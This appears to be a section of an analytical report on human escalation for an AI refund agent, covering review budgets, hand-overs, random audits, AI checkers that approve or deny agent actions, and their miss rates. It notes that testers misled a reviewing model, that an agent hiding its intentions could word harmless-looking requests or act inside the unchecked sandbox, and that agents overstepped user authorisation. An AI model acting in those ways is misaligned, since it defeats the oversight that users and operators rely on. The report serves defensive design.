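**The review budget.** The 130 review places for doubtful cases should go to those where a review prevents the largest expected loss. A €200 refund with a 15% chance of error has an expected loss of €30, while a €15 refund with a 40% chance of error has an expected loss of only €6. A simple confidence threshold would select the smaller refund because it is more likely to be wrong. If a review costs €10, the shop should pay the smaller refund without one.

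The agent's confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right, but the shop can estimate the chance of error from thousands of old refund requests, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did for their models. The shop should also count the full loss to a customer who is wrongly refused.

Under the holding rule, the shop shouldn't make the customer's position worse while a case waits. It can keep the replacement order open, pause the return period and give the customer a date for the decision. If nobody has reviewed the case within two days, it could pay refunds of up to €50 automatically and move larger ones to the front of the queue.

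IMDA advises denying an action by default if no supervisor is available. That is sensible when the action is deleting a database. But if the shop refuses refund requests by default when no one has reviewed them, understaffing saves it money at the customer's expense, much as California's claimants went unpaid while they waited for staff.

When an agent hands over a case, the reviewer should get the customer's own message, the order and delivery records, a log of what the agent has done and which steps can be undone, the reason for escalation, and a specific question to answer. Software should copy the messages and records from the original systems so that the agent can't leave anything out.

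The closest test used an AI system as the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Including those made the checker worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. So the hand-over should include the customer's words, while the agent's argument could come last or be left out. People might react differently from the checker, and they would need more time to read the records.

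IMDA recommends keeping requests short, leaving out long logs and including the risk or a confidence score. Its example is Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which explains complicated commands in plain language. This helps users who can't read the command, but they also can't tell if the explanation is wrong. The shop could show a short summary first, with each claim linked to the record behind it.

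**Time and authority.** Six minutes should be enough to read a short file and sometimes to message the customer. Reviewers also need permission to pay, refuse, reverse the agent's steps and depart from the usual policy. Their manager shouldn't set a target for how often they agree with the agent, since NaviHealth's staff came under pressure to keep to the company's forecasts. The shop should reward good work on escalated cases as much as on other cases, which Alibaba apparently didn't do.

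The shop could have dedicated reviewers or, like Alibaba, let customer service staff divide their time between reviews and ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues think dedicated reviewers might notice trouble sooner, but these reviewers could lose touch with ordinary customers' problems and burn out from dealing mostly with frustrated people. Rotating staff might be a reasonable compromise.

**Random checks.** Reviewers should re-decide 100 randomly chosen completed cases a day without seeing the agent's decision, using evidence the agent may not have had, such as photos from the courier. If they find mistakes in 2% of cases over 20 days, the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. Unlike complaints, these checks also reveal refunds the shop shouldn't have paid.

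Every message from the agent should include a button that puts the customer directly into the human reviewers' queue. The shop's ordinary software should operate the button, because the agent might fail to pass on the request. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, lists among its faults an "escalation lockout" after a customer said "nevermind". Customers can also report mistakes that the agent is confident about, as successful appeals show.

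The evidence for these choices is uneven:

| Choice | Main cost | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory triggers | Honest customers wait for large refunds | Tencent uses approval rules in CodeBuddy, but IMDA's account gives no error rates |
| Review budget | Some doubtful cases get no review | No known test; simulations cover content moderation |
| Holding rule | The shop pays some undeserved small refunds | No known test |
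| Hand-over from original records | More reading, and work to connect the systems | Tested with an AI reviewer, not with people |
| Time and authority | 50 staff hours a day for all 500 cases | Alibaba's experiment links late hand-overs to less effort and worse results |
| Random checks | 10 of those 50 hours | Human review of the ordering agent found many faults that its automatic check missed |
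| Button to reach a person | 15 of those 50 hours, some on easy requests | No known test of a separate button |

### A second AI as the first reviewer

People can't check every action an agent takes, so some companies have put a second AI system between the agent and the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate model approves or denies the request.

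In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore faced three requests instead of the 720 they would have faced without the reviewing model, which could leave them far more attention for each one.

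The reviewing model caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went further than it should, and 99.3% of attacks, of several kinds, that used hidden instructions. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

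Anthropic's checker works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to be cautious, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviews the flagged actions, which reduces that rate to 0.4%. But the two stages together miss 17% of the real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

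In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a user's request that Claude "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A refund agent's checker could similarly take a customer's "just sort it out" as consent to cancel their whole subscription.

A second AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of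 models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Using a different kind of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models designed to make judgments. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of these models, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters or their unwritten scoring conventions.

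Some evidence favours mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them. Replacing one review with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other company's top model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors, and the experiment didn't test agents' actions.

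An escalation design can look better than it is when the AI checking decisions shares blind spots with the AI making them. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 correct ones a day. If a second AI has the same error rates as Anthropic's checker had on coding, it misses 17% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the correct ones. It then flags about 205 cases, far more than the 130 places in the shop's queue for doubtful cases, and misses 34 errors. If shared blind spots cause it to miss half of the errors, it flags about 139 cases and misses 100 errors. The queue is then almost the right length, but only because the second AI misses more errors.

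The result also depends on what the shop does with the second AI's warnings. At the company behind the ordering agent, human reviewers found 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, while the automatic quality gate flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI judge had noted a possible fault in 125, but none of these notes triggered the gate. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and the company had never connected it to the judge's scores. The judge also had no category for problems such as a wrong order total, so it filed nearly all its notes about carts and confirmations under "brand voice". This is a small study by the agent's own developer, but any company could check for the same fault by planting a few bad conversations and seeing whether they reach a person.

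Anyone who upgrades the agent should test the second AI again. Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that AI judges made different errors on different versions of an agent. On comparable coding tasks, they were more likely to accept a failed solution if it came from a more capable agent. In customer service tests, one judge penalised an agent for a harmless habit and so rated it below an agent with a lower official score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and recommends that people audit a random sample with known selection probabilities. The full procedure still needs a trial on real agents.

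For the refund agent, it would be sensible to let the second AI send extra cases to people but not let it clear any of the 120 cases that a fixed rule sends. Some of the 100 random checks should also come from refunds that the second AI approved.

### Published guidance

The published advice largely agrees on when an agent should stop. OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. IMDA adds unusual behaviour as a reason to stop, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the spending exceeds a limit.

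Advice on what happens next varies more. Anthropic stops Claude and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If no user is available, the software ends the session. This is safe for most coding work, but a refund agent that shut down after cancelling a replacement order could leave the customer with neither the replacement nor a refund. Tallam's option of rolling back completed steps would suit that situation better.

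OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions until the company using the agent has more confidence in it, but doesn't give a figure for how much is enough. If reviewers carefully check 1,000 large refunds and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. At that rate, errors on a €400 refund would cost at most €1.20 on average, so the shop could reasonably raise its €300 limit. For a deletion that could cost €1 million, a 0.3% error rate would still mean an expected loss of €3,000. The shop should restart its count of checked cases when it changes the model.

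IMDA gives the most detailed advice about reviewers. It suggests tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, and warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. Planted cases would be a better test of that. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring reviewers to give written reasons before they approve or reject. Requiring reasons for both is a good idea, because agreeing with the agent then takes as much work as disagreeing.

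IMDA would also let users set some of their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. That works well when users want to be more careful than the company, but many want fewer interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which could run almost any program. Anthropic's auto mode suspends broad permissions like these so the checker can examine the commands they would have let through. A company could similarly let users tighten its limits freely but loosen them only for specific, low-risk actions.
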